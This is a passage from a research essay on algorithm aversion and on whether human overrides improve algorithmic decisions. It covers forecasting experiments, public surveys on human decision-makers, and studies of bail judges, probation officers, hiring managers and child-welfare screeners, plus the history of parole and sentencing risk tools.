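A rough calculation shows why an institution might allow people a small veto to get them to use a model. In a third study using the same task, people who relied on their own forecasts missed by 24.5 points on average, and people who relied on the model missed by 18.2. If 100 people receive the two-point allowance, about 21 use the model who otherwise would not, and each gains roughly 6.3 points of accuracy before making any adjustments. Another 47 would have used it anyway. If all 68 adjust by 1.33 points, always in the wrong direction, the new users still gain about 104 points in total, while the others lose about 63. The comparison is imperfect because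 people chose their own method, but even on this pessimistic assumption the veto improves accuracy overall.

This argument supports a much smaller veto than most sign-off requirements grant. In the third study, people who chose to adjust the model's forecasts without limit missed by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 17.9 for those who chose a ten-point limit. After the first round, in which the researchers assigned the methods, people with the limit were about as satisfied as people without one.

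The same study gives some evidence on whether people later give up their control. After a first round of forecasts, 30% of those who had been free to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged in the next round, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it unchanged. Having control may therefore make people more willing to give it up, although about half of those who had it chose to keep it. The difference may also be because the forced group had made no forecasts of their own and so had received no feedback on their own mistakes.

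### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often give an algorithm's advice more weight than a human's. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, read that another estimate was 163 pounds, and guessed again, with a chance to win $10 for accuracy. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm and others that it came from people in an earlier study. It was the same average of earlier guesses either way. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

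weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

People relied more on advice labeled as an algorithm's than on advice labeled as people's. When guessing a weight, they moved an average of 45% of the way toward the algorithm's advice, equivalent to changing a guess from 143 pounds to 152 after reading 163, compared with 30% for the people's advice. The gap was similar when people forecast the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (38% against 26%). Before learning the result of the attraction experiment, 119 researchers predicted it, and on average they expected people to favor the human advice.

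In an experiment with 671 participants, people gave an algorithm's advice too little weight. The algorithm averaged 314 people's guesses, while the human adviser was one person picked from the same group. Participants would have done best to adopt the algorithm's answer outright (a weight of 1), but they gave it an average weight of only 0.34.

Professionals listened to algorithms even less. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 people who worked in US national security, many of whom made forecasts for a living. The tasks included estimating the chance that Britain would start the process of leaving the EU by a certain date. The public gave more weight to algorithmic than to human advice. The professionals heavily discounted both, so their forecasts were less accurate than those of members of the public who had received the algorithm's advice. The accuracy result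 is weak evidence because it rests on only three forecasting questions, but the discounting fits what Grove and Meehl described among psychologists. It also suggests that some apparent hostility to machines is a general unwillingness to take advice.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues showed people no record of the algorithm's performance, and people in the 2015 studies who saw no record also preferred the algorithm or were roughly indifferent. It also matters whose judgment the algorithm would replace. In the no-record version of the airline task, Logg and colleagues had some people choose between the algorithm's judgment and their own, and others between the algorithm's and another participant's. The table shows their results alongside those for the math test.

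| Source | Alternative to the algorithm | What people knew about its accuracy | Could they adjust it? | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues | Another participant's estimate | Nothing | No | 88% |
| Logg and colleagues | Their own estimate | Nothing | No | 66% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, online | Their own estimates | Its average error | No | 47% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, online | Their own estimates | Its average error | By up to 2 points | 68% |

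The experiments used different tasks, so the gap between 66% and 47% can't be attributed to the error figure alone. They also had people respond in different ways. When an experiment measures weight on advice, people can move part of the way toward the algorithm's answer, whereas an all-or-nothing choice turns a mild preference for their own judgment into complete rejection.

These differences create a problem for any institution that wants proof before it gives up human review. A fair trial records the machine's mistakes, and seeing mistakes turned people against the model. But the participants in 2015 saw the errors one at a time, while a hospital board would normally see a summary of the human and machine error rates side by side. A summary might damage confidence less, though these experiments didn't test that.

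### Competing explanations

Unequal forgiveness is only one possible cause. People might also choose a human because they would accept worse forecasts on average for a better chance of a perfect one. Dietvorst and colleagues found evidence against this in the airline studies, where every group they asked thought the model was more likely than a person to be exactly right.

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) later found evidence that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. If an algorithm always misses by 10 points, while a person is exactly right half the time and misses by 24 the other half, the person's average error is larger, at 12. But if disappointment grows with the square root of the error, the algorithm causes an average disappointment of 3.2 and the person about 2.4, so the person looks better. This preference should matter most where outcomes are hard to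 predict, and airline traffic is fairly predictable. The admissions task was harder, and its results were mixed. People who had seen only the model's record expected 28% of its estimates and 33% of their own to fall within five points of the truth. People who had seen both records expected the model to do better, at 37% against 32%.

Patients may feel that a machine will miss what is special about them. Longoni and colleagues (2019) called this uniqueness neglect and found that people who saw themselves as more unusual resisted medical AI more. The resistance went away when the researchers described the care as personalized, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a human provider's decision. A doctor's signature meets that last condition even if the doctor never changes the AI's recommendation.

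Some people object to machines making moral choices at all. Bigman and Gray (2018) found this objection in decisions about driving, law, medicine and war, and linked it to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. It persisted even when the machine's decision had a good outcome. Limiting the machine to advice reduced the objection, which again favors keeping a person in charge however accurate the machine is.

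### How much does ability matter?

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations when it seemed more capable than humans and the decision did not seem to need personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans by an average of 0.50 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen rating of the human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 64% of the time.

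The most relevant cases are those where AI seemed more capable but people wanted personal treatment. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports 27 such results, from 3,400 participants, with an average preference of 0.43 for the human, about as large as when AI seemed less capable. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, concludes in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people don't necessarily prefer AI just because they think it is highly capable. They tend to favor it for detecting fraud, for example, but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

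MIT Sloan explains that a group of coders rated how capable AI seemed in each setting. A high rating therefore reflects AI's reputation for that kind of work, and most participants had probably not seen a demonstration. The result shows that a good reputation isn't enough to make people accept AI where they want personal attention, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a convincing trial.

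The preference for humans may also be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 results from consumer research, found a smaller average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion had almost disappeared in the most recent years, especially for judgments of competence, and was weaker in more realistic studies. Some of the aversion in older experiments may therefore come from asking people about unfamiliar machines in artificial situations.

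Experiments with language models suggest that choice still matters after people have used the technology. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) analyzed conversations in which 944 people sought support from another person or from a chatbot (ChatGPT in one study, Claude in another). AI support was better only for people who had chosen it, though the experience also shifted the preferences of those who had not. People also want more than accuracy from a machine. In a survey in *Position* (2026), 86.6% of participants could imagine a situation in which they would prefer an AI that reasons like a thoughtful person over equally accurate alternatives. Imagining one such situation is easy, so the result doesn't show how often this preference would determine their choice.

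Language models show a similar bias. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that every model tested gave human experts higher trust ratings than algorithms, though the gap was smaller for larger models. The models included Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3, which are now old, so the result may not hold for current models.

### Does the public want a person to have the final say?

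The closest test of whether better accuracy makes up for the loss of a human decision-maker comes from hiring. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between two imaginary hiring systems, eight times each. The systems varied randomly in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and four other features. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects a system's chance of being chosen.

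Having a human make the decision raised support by 27 percentage points compared with AI deciding alone. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5 points. All else equal, an AI that wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants would therefore get about as much support as a human-led process that wrongly rejected 30%. These are averages, and individuals may weigh the two differently.

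The human's advantage didn't shrink as errors became rarer. It was 24 points at a 30% error rate and 29 points at both 20% and 10%. This suggests that people didn't want a human mainly to catch errors. But 10% is still a lot of wrongful rejections, and the experiment can't show what people would choose if the machine almost never made one.

The job seekers cared less about what the human would examine. They gave almost as much credit to a system in which AI screened applicants first (26 points) as to one in which AI only made suggestions (29 points). When AI screens first, no human sees the applications it rejects, so no human can correct a wrongful rejection. An employer could apparently satisfy much of the demand for a human decision-maker without having anyone review the rejections.

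Other protections might replace part of the human's role. A right to have a person review a rejection added 16 points, and a right to ask for a human evaluation from the start added 13. Together they add almost as much as having a human decide every case. They would narrow the human's role to examining the cases that applicants brought forward.

Surveys in other areas also find support for human decisions. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States about health insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. Participants preferred human decisions in three of the four settings, mainly because they thought people could understand context and weigh things that data leave out. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents, average trust was about the same for a human working with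 AI (3.43) and a human alone (3.41), but lower for an AI agent alone (3.02).

Public demand for human control hasn't always fallen as AI has become more capable. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares surveys of representative samples of about 1,500 Swiss adults, taken in early 2022 and in mid-2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%, and the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%. Opinion may have moved again since 2023, and the surveys can't separate the effect of better AI from that of heavier news coverage. Still, the results count against the idea that the public gives up human control as soon as machines visibly improve.

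### From one person's choice to an institution's rule

In most of the forecasting experiments, people chose a method for themselves, with a small bonus at stake. A sign-off requirement covers many people, and the person who writes it often isn't the one whose judgment the machine would replace. Overconfidence in one's own judgment can explain why a doctor or analyst ignores an algorithm, but it can explain a sign-off requirement only where such professionals write the rules or have enough influence over those who do. An administrator comparing staff with a machine is more like the participants who chose between an algorithm and a stranger, 88% of whom picked the algorithm.

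That administrator could also be less forgiving of the model's errors than of a person's, since seeing the model err put people off it even when the alternative was to rely on a stranger. Dietvorst and colleagues expect less resistance when people don't see the errors or don't see the algorithm, as when a doctor uses one out of the patient's sight. If this is right, human review should last longest where machine errors are public and easy to recognize, even if the machine makes fewer errors than people do.

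The adjustment effect gives managers a reason to let staff change a machine's output, because staff may otherwise refuse to use it. It doesn't explain why someone must approve every case. The participants wanted permission to change the output, and an employer could give them that while letting the output take effect unless they changed it.

Public demand for a human decision-maker is probably a better explanation for a formal rule, especially as better accuracy did not weaken that demand in the hiring experiment. But the demand has to influence whoever sets the rule. Wang and colleagues found that job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5 and their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. Employers may therefore lose few applicants by removing the human, in which case pressure to keep one would have to come from regulators or courts. Public agencies are more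 exposed to public pressure, and Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, warn that officials who use algorithms might face serious public resistance. Those officials may not object to algorithms that make decisions about other people, since the patients in Longoni and colleagues' experiments stopped resisting medical AI when it was treating someone else.

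## Does the power to override improve the result?

A limited power to override a model can be worth granting because it gets people to use the model. Most sign-off requirements rest on the stronger claim that a person reviewing each decision will catch the machine's mistakes. This review improves decisions only if enough of the reviewer's reversals are right.

Suppose a machine is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a reviewer reverses 20 of its decisions. If the reviewer picks the 20 at random, about 16 of them will have been right and 4 wrong, so accuracy falls to 80 − 16 + 4 = 68. If 12 of the 20 were real errors, accuracy rises to 80 + 12 − 8 = 84. In general,

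change in correct decisions = reversals × (2 × share of reversals that are right − 1).

When both kinds of error cost the same, overriding pays only if more than half of the reversals are right.

| Machine right, per 100 | Reversals | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20, at random | 4 | 16 | 68 |
| 80 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| 80 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 84 |
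| 95 | 20 | 5 (all of them) | 15 | 85 |

A better machine is harder to improve on. In the last row, the machine makes only five errors, so a reviewer who reverses ten or more decisions can't raise accuracy, even by catching all five. A reviewer whose habits suited a mediocre machine would have to override much less often after an upgrade.

### Bail judges and the people they detained

In one large mid-Atlantic city, a points-based algorithm recommends release or detention for each arrested person, and the judge may override it for any reason. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided there between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. By law they could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again,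 so the rate of such misconduct is a fair measure of how well they did.

The selective labels problem could invalidate the comparison between judges and the algorithm, because the records don't show how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about every detained defendant.

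Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the court's rota, which assigns cases to judges almost at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. If one judge released everybody below a certain risk score, that judge's cases would show the misconduct rate for the whole group. Where no judge released quite everybody in that group, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate among those released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for different risk scores to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at any release rate. Then they compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a lenient judge would not look unskilled just for releasing more people.

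They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had picked the same number of people to release. About 69% of the judges did worse than a random draw would have, though that estimate has a standard error of 14 points. The 90% estimate is more robust. When the researchers extended the lines only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the answer least favorable to the algorithm beyond that point, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The share was 91% when each type of misconduct was weighted by its cost to society, so the judges were not accepting more missed court dates in exchange for fewer violent crimes.

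These judges had little opportunity to learn anything decisive. They usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing. The hearing took less than five minutes by video, and the judges typically asked no questions. Judges who question defendants and hear proper argument might do better.

### Probation officers who mostly raise the risk

US federal probation officers use a tally of 15 factors to sort the people they supervise into four risk levels. With a supervisor's approval, an officer can move someone to a different level. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) analyzed the records of 259,571 people and found that officers had overridden the tally for 10.6% of them, nearly always to a higher risk level. Yet 15.0% of the people with overrides were rearrested within two years, compared with 18.9% of the whole sample.

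Those two figures make the officers look worse than they were, because the people they moved up had lower scores to begin with. A more informative measure is how well each set of levels ranked the overridden people. On the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the original levels scored 0.67 and the adjusted levels 0.56.

Even that overstates the harm from professional judgment, since about half of the overrides followed a policy for whole categories of people, chiefly those convicted of sex offenses. Officers put 93% of the sex-offense group in the top level, so the level did little to rank them. Where officers used their own discretion, the score still fell, but only from 0.67 to 0.63. Among people with discretionary overrides, those whom officers placed at the highest level had a rearrest rate of 21.7%, compared with 29.3% for those whom the tally had placed at the second-highest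 level.

Closer supervision might prevent crime, so a sound decision to raise someone's supervision level could look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues answer that the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both sets of levels. But both figures count the same rearrests of the same people, so they would match whether or not supervision prevented any crime. The data therefore can't fully separate poor judgment from effective supervision.

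The officers' written reasons suggest that their judgment was part of the problem. More than half of their reasons for discretionary overrides concerned things the tally already measures, such as drug problems and criminal history. An officer who raises someone's level for a drug problem that has already added points is counting that problem twice.

The pattern is similar in Canada. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) covers 40,539 people in Ontario. Staff overrode 15.4% of risk levels, raising the level in 94.1% of those cases, and the adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well. Caution alone doesn't explain such results. In another Canadian study, cited by Cohen and colleagues, staff lowered more levels than they raised, and prediction still got worse.

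Cohen and colleagues would nonetheless keep overrides and use them sparingly. They worry that officers who lost the power to override might manipulate the scores, or quietly supervise low-risk people more closely than the rules require. This is an argument for keeping the veto to secure cooperation, much like the one from the forecasting experiments, and it holds whether or not the overrides are right.

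### Hiring managers who made exceptions

Managers who overrode a hiring test also got worse results at 15 companies that hired for low-skilled service jobs. Each applicant took an online test that produced a green, yellow or red rating, and managers could hire whomever they liked. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017), in *Discretion in Hiring*, measured how long the new employees stayed, which mattered because half of them left within about 99 days and the companies paid for several weeks of training. Introducing the test lengthened job tenure by about 25%. But among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those who overrode the ratings one standard deviation more than average had hires who stayed about 6% less time.

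This study also had missing outcomes, because rejected applicants have no tenure to measure. Hoffman and colleagues partly got around this by looking at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and who were hired later. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. The gap between passed-over greens and the yellows hired ahead of them was only 4%, too small to distinguish from chance. If the managers had known something important that the test missed, the people they hired as exceptions should have stayed longer than the people they passed over.

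The companies did not record job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be yellow applicants hired after every green applicant had turned the job down. However, the results were similar where there were at least as many green applicants as hires. The study also found no sign that managers were choosing faster workers at the expense of longer tenure, although only about a quarter of hires had productivity records. Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's impressions might be more valuable in complex jobs or in teams.

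### Screeners who caught a faulty score

The best evidence for the power to override comes from a malfunction in a child-welfare program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline screeners there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The program gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20, and above a certain threshold a screener needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. After the program launched in 2016, the county discovered that a fault had been entering zeros for some of the inputs to the score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and checked whether screeners had followed the wrong ones.

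Screeners often did not follow the scores that were wrong. Of the reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. This seems to have been good judgment, since more than half of the underscored families they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Screeners were less consistent when the displayed score was too high. They investigated 57% of the reports that the program had wrongly put above the approval threshold, compared with 66% of all reports above it, but they hardly corrected overestimates lower on the scale.

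De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the screeners could hear the call and look up the county's records themselves, so they had some information that the fault in the score did not affect. They had also learned the job before the program existed. Nobody knows whether recruits who have always worked with a score would do as well.

The study judged screeners against the score the program would have produced without the fault. It therefore shows that they could stand in for the program when it broke, not that they predict harm better than a working program. The bail and probation studies did not test whether people could stand in for a broken program.

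### When the person was better to begin with

In the Dane County bail trial, the formula alone did worse than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested how that ranking changes when needless cash bail counts from 0.01 to 100 times as heavily as a new crime by someone released on a signature bond. The judge was clearly better at weights of 1.78 and above. At lower weights, neither was clearly better.

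This result need not contradict the mid-Atlantic results, because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues had the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, which tests only how well it ranks defendants. The Dane County study used the formula's recommendations unchanged, and they were harsher than the judge's decisions. A formula can rank people well and still recommend bail too often. If that was the problem in Dane County, officials could fix it by moving the cutoff, without having anyone review each case.

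Laboratory studies suggest that the value of a human decision-maker depends heavily on whether the person or the AI performs better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Where people were better alone, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54.

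One set of experiments in the collection found both patterns using the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying bird pictures were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. Two popular remedies, showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence level, made no significant difference on average.

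The results varied widely, and many came from artificial tasks with AI systems that are now old, so the pooled figures are a poor guide to what any particular hospital or court should expect. But where the AI alone did better than people alone, people with the AI still outperformed people without it by 0.74 standard deviations. An agency that gives its staff a superior machine will therefore probably see its results improve. It may credit the partnership, even though it would do better still if staff left the machine's decisions unchanged. It can find this out only by measuring the machine alone, which it has little reason to do if it requires a signature on every decision.

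### What good overrides rest on

The 10% of bail judges who beat the algorithm are the best clue to what makes a veto useful. To study them, Angelova and colleagues split the judges into a group likely to do worse than the algorithm and a smaller group with a better chance of beating it. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so how often judges override it doesn't show how good their overrides are. Years of experience and a law degree made no significant difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

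The researchers then modeled each group's decisions using the facts available to the algorithm. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as Goldberg's clinicians had in 1970, while the stronger judges did better than theirs. The model already captured how the stronger judges usually weighed those facts, so their advantage over it probably came from information the algorithm lacked.

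Both groups had access to such information but used it differently. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or who had an out-of-state address, though neither predicts misconduct well. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which do predict it. In a survey, they also gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges emphasized mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail.

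Weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After hearing the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer of their other defendants over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' release rate barely changed.

A useful override draws on a fact that is missing from the machine's data and relevant to the outcome. The Allegheny screeners had such facts because the fault had removed them from the score, but the probation officers who counted drug problems twice did not. This is the broken-leg case in practice. An institution could test each override by asking the reviewer to name the new fact, and refuse the override if the score already accounts for it.

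An alternative is to give the veto only to people who use it well. In the bail data, this skill persisted. A judge whose early cases suggested a misconduct rate one point worse than the algorithm's was, on average, 0.69 points worse in later cases. But Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify how well each judge performs, even with hundreds of cases per judge. Most institutions have less data than that, so they would find it easier to restrict the grounds for an override than to choose who may make one.

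### Unequal costs and rare failures

Average accuracy treats all errors alike, which is sometimes absurd. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that an unneeded child-welfare investigation burdens a family, while a missed risk can end in a child's death. If the worse error costs c times as much as the milder one, an override that guards against the worse error pays whenever its chance of being right exceeds

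1 / (1 + c).

With c at 20, a screener who insists on investigating a low-scored report needs to be right only about one time in 21, while one who dismisses a high-scored report has to be right more than 20 times in 21. Probation officers who nearly always raise the risk level may be following a rough version of this logic, which would not improve their results on a test that counts every rearrest equally.

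When one kind of error is worse than another, that justifies caution, but it doesn't by itself justify a human veto. If missing a child in danger is 20 times worse than a needless visit, the county can lower the score at which the program recommends a visit, and the change will apply to every family consistently. A reviewer is more useful for catching failures that the program's designers didn't anticipate.

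Studies of average accuracy are poorly suited to detecting that value. If a machine makes a disastrous error in one case out of 10,000, a study of 2,000 cases has about an 82% chance of containing none. Software errors also come in clusters, because a fault affects every similar case until somebody fixes it. Suppose that reviewers make 100 more mistakes a year than they correct, but that once every five years a fault causes 3,000 wrong decisions and they correct a third of them. Over the five years, the veto adds 500 errors and prevents 1,000. An evaluation in any of the four years without a fault would correctly find that the reviewers did harm that year.

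These figures are invented, and the real ones are seldom known. An institution that keeps a veto as insurance should therefore compare it with safeguards that take less work. Allegheny's screeners corrected many individual cases, but De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners might have spotted the underlying fault if the program had displayed the facts it was using. Routinely checking those facts against the county's records would probably have exposed the zeros sooner, without anyone approving each decision. Case-by-case review works better when a fault leaves no trace in the data and is obvious only to someone who has heard the call, but it requires people who can still do the job without the score.

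## What happened to human discretion in parole, bail and sentencing?

American parole boards and courts have used prediction formulas for about ninety years. In that time, lawmakers have bound officials to fixed rules more than once, but rarely because a formula had predicted better than the officials.

### Prediction tables and binding guidelines

Illinois was the first state to use Burgess's tally. In 1933 it began hiring sociologists to calculate each prisoner's chances on parole from tables of past cases. The parole board got the estimate along with the rest of the file and could ignore it. Few other states followed before the 1970s.

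The federal parole board adopted a score mainly to answer complaints about fairness. Critics said the board gave no reasons for its decisions and treated similar prisoners differently. Researchers led by Don Gottfredson and Leslie Wilkins studied its past decisions and found that members relied heavily on how serious the crime was and how likely the prisoner seemed to reoffend. The board turned that pattern into a grid. One axis was the seriousness of the offense, and the other was the Salient Factor Score, a tally of facts such as prior convictions and age at first imprisonment. Each cell gave a range of months to serve. The board piloted the grid in 1972 and soon extended it nationwide. In 1976 Congress wrote parole guidelines into law. Officials could still go outside the range for good cause if they gave the prisoner specific written reasons.

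The score predicted reoffending, but the ranges came largely from the board's habits. The grid mostly made officials apply those habits consistently, much as Goldberg's equations consistently applied clinicians' habits.

Congress restricted judges more tightly with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. Before the act, two people with similar records could get very different federal sentences for the same crime, depending on the judge. The guidelines that took effect in 1987 placed every case in a table of 43 offense levels and six criminal history categories. A judge had to stay within the table's sentencing range unless the case involved a circumstance that the US Sentencing Commission had not adequately considered. That exception resembles a veto limited to "broken-leg" cases, in which a person knows an unusual fact that the formula leaves out. But the table was mostly a scale of punishments,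 and nobody had to show that it predicted anything better than judges could. The same act abolished parole for new federal crimes, ending both the parole board's decision and the score's role in it.

The Supreme Court gave judges back their discretion in *United States v. Booker* (2005), again for a reason unrelated to accuracy. A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of a crack cocaine offense that carried at most about 22 years under the guidelines. At sentencing, the judge found that Booker had possessed another 566 grams and imposed 30 years. The Court held that binding guidelines can't raise a sentence based on facts no jury has found. It made the guidelines advisory, though it could have required juries to find those facts instead. Federal judges must still calculate the guideline range, but they now sentence outside it much more often.

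### The proposal to replace clinicians

The most explicit call to remove human discretion came from forensic psychologists, who assess whether offenders and psychiatric patients are likely to become violent. In *Violent Offenders*, Quinsey, Harris and colleagues (1998) recommended the "complete replacement" of existing practice with actuarial methods. Their own instrument, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, has 12 weighted items and came from a study of 618 men who had been at a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario. The group had earlier let clinicians adjust the actuarial estimate by about 10%, but now withdrew that allowance, arguing that clinical judgment was so much worse that including it would make the estimate less accurate.

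Much of forensic practice settled on structured professional judgment, in which an assessor rates a fixed list of risk factors that research has linked to violence, but no formula turns the ratings into a decision. The best-known list, the HCR-20, has ten items on the person's history, five on their present mental state and five on their future circumstances. After rating all 20, the assessor judges the overall risk to be low, moderate or high. Someone with few risk factors can still be rated high if, for example, they have made a specific threat. The HCR-20's lead author, Christopher Webster, had worked on the earlier scheme with Quinsey's group. Supporters argue that clinicians have to prevent violence as well as predict it, and that a total score doesn't tell them what to treat.

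Yang, Wong and Coid (2010), in *The Efficacy of Violence Prediction*, pooled studies of nine tools, including both formulas and structured judgment, and found that they predicted violence about equally well. The success of structured judgment is therefore not a clear example of a profession rejecting a superior method. Quinsey's group had a strong case against unaided judgment, but the profession adopted an alternative that kept a person in charge with little apparent loss of accuracy.

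Correctional services reached a similar compromise with more mechanical tools. *Classification for Effective Rehabilitation* (Andrews, Bonta and Hoge, 1990) set out principles that many probation and prison services later adopted. One is that the professional considers the score but keeps the power to override it. In the Ontario and US probation data, officers who used that power usually made the ranking worse, but the principle has survived.

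### What a bail algorithm could have achieved

Risk scores spread quickly through American courts in the 2010s. The foundation now called Arnold Ventures developed the Public Safety Assessment, the tool in the Dane County trial, from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. The foundation designed the tool to assist judges, according to *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. By 2020 every state was using an algorithm somewhere in its criminal justice system.

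The strongest evidence that an algorithm could do better than judges came from New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a program on several hundred thousand arrests from 2008 to 2013. Because outcomes are known only for released defendants (the selective labels problem), they started with defendants whom the most lenient judges had released. The program then chose which of them to jail until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would. Judges saw similar mixes of defendants, so the researchers could compare the program's choices with the stricter judges' choices.

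In a wider simulation, the program could have reduced failures to appear in court by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. Failure to appear was the only risk that New York law allowed judges to consider. The judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants. The simulation also produced smaller racial disparities than the judges' decisions did.

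These estimates assume that the program decides alone. New York has kept its judges in charge, as have most places that use such scores. In San Francisco, for instance, the probation department uses the Public Safety Assessment to make a recommendation to a judge, according to the city's Superior Court. Training slides from the Center for Effective Public Policy (2025) describe pretrial assessments as "a tool, not a decision-maker".

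### What judges did with the scores

Kentucky has calculated pretrial risk scores since 1976. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the version in use from March 2011 added up points from 12 questions. A new charge while another case was pending counted for 7 points, and a prior failure to appear, a misdemeanor record and a history of drug or alcohol abuse counted for 2 each. Someone with all four had 13 points, the top of the moderate range. A prior felony conviction would add one more point, which would make that person high risk. Judges learned only whether the risk was low, moderate or high.

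In the months before a new law took effect in June 2011, 90% of cases scored as low or moderate risk, but judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32% of those cases. The law recommended release without money bail in all of them. Stevenson (2018) found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* that judges changed their bail decisions, but the share of defendants who got out of jail rose only slightly. Over time, judges drifted back to their old habits.

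Judges had the risk levels both before and after the law, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) could study the effect of adding a recommendation. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases, compared with the trend in high-risk cases. The recommendation was based on the same risk levels, so it should have changed nothing if judges used the algorithm only to improve their predictions. A 50% rise from 32% would bring the share of lenient decisions in low- and moderate-risk cases to about 48%, so judges were still going against the recommendation in roughly half of them.

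Part of the rise could have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law required them to look. Albright estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases close to the cutoff. It also raised them by about 15 percentage points among people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors, even though the risk level gave judges almost no new information about them.

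Albright argues that the recommendation shielded judges from blame, because if someone they released then committed a crime, some of the blame would fall on whoever wrote the recommendation. The results fit that explanation, but the judges may instead have been following the legislature's wishes, which would produce the same pattern.

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration. The 2019 version of the paper (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) shows that judges did use the scores. People who scored just low enough to be recommended for an alternative to jail or prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated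 than people just on the other side of the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. However, fewer than half of all those with such a recommendation avoided incarceration, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

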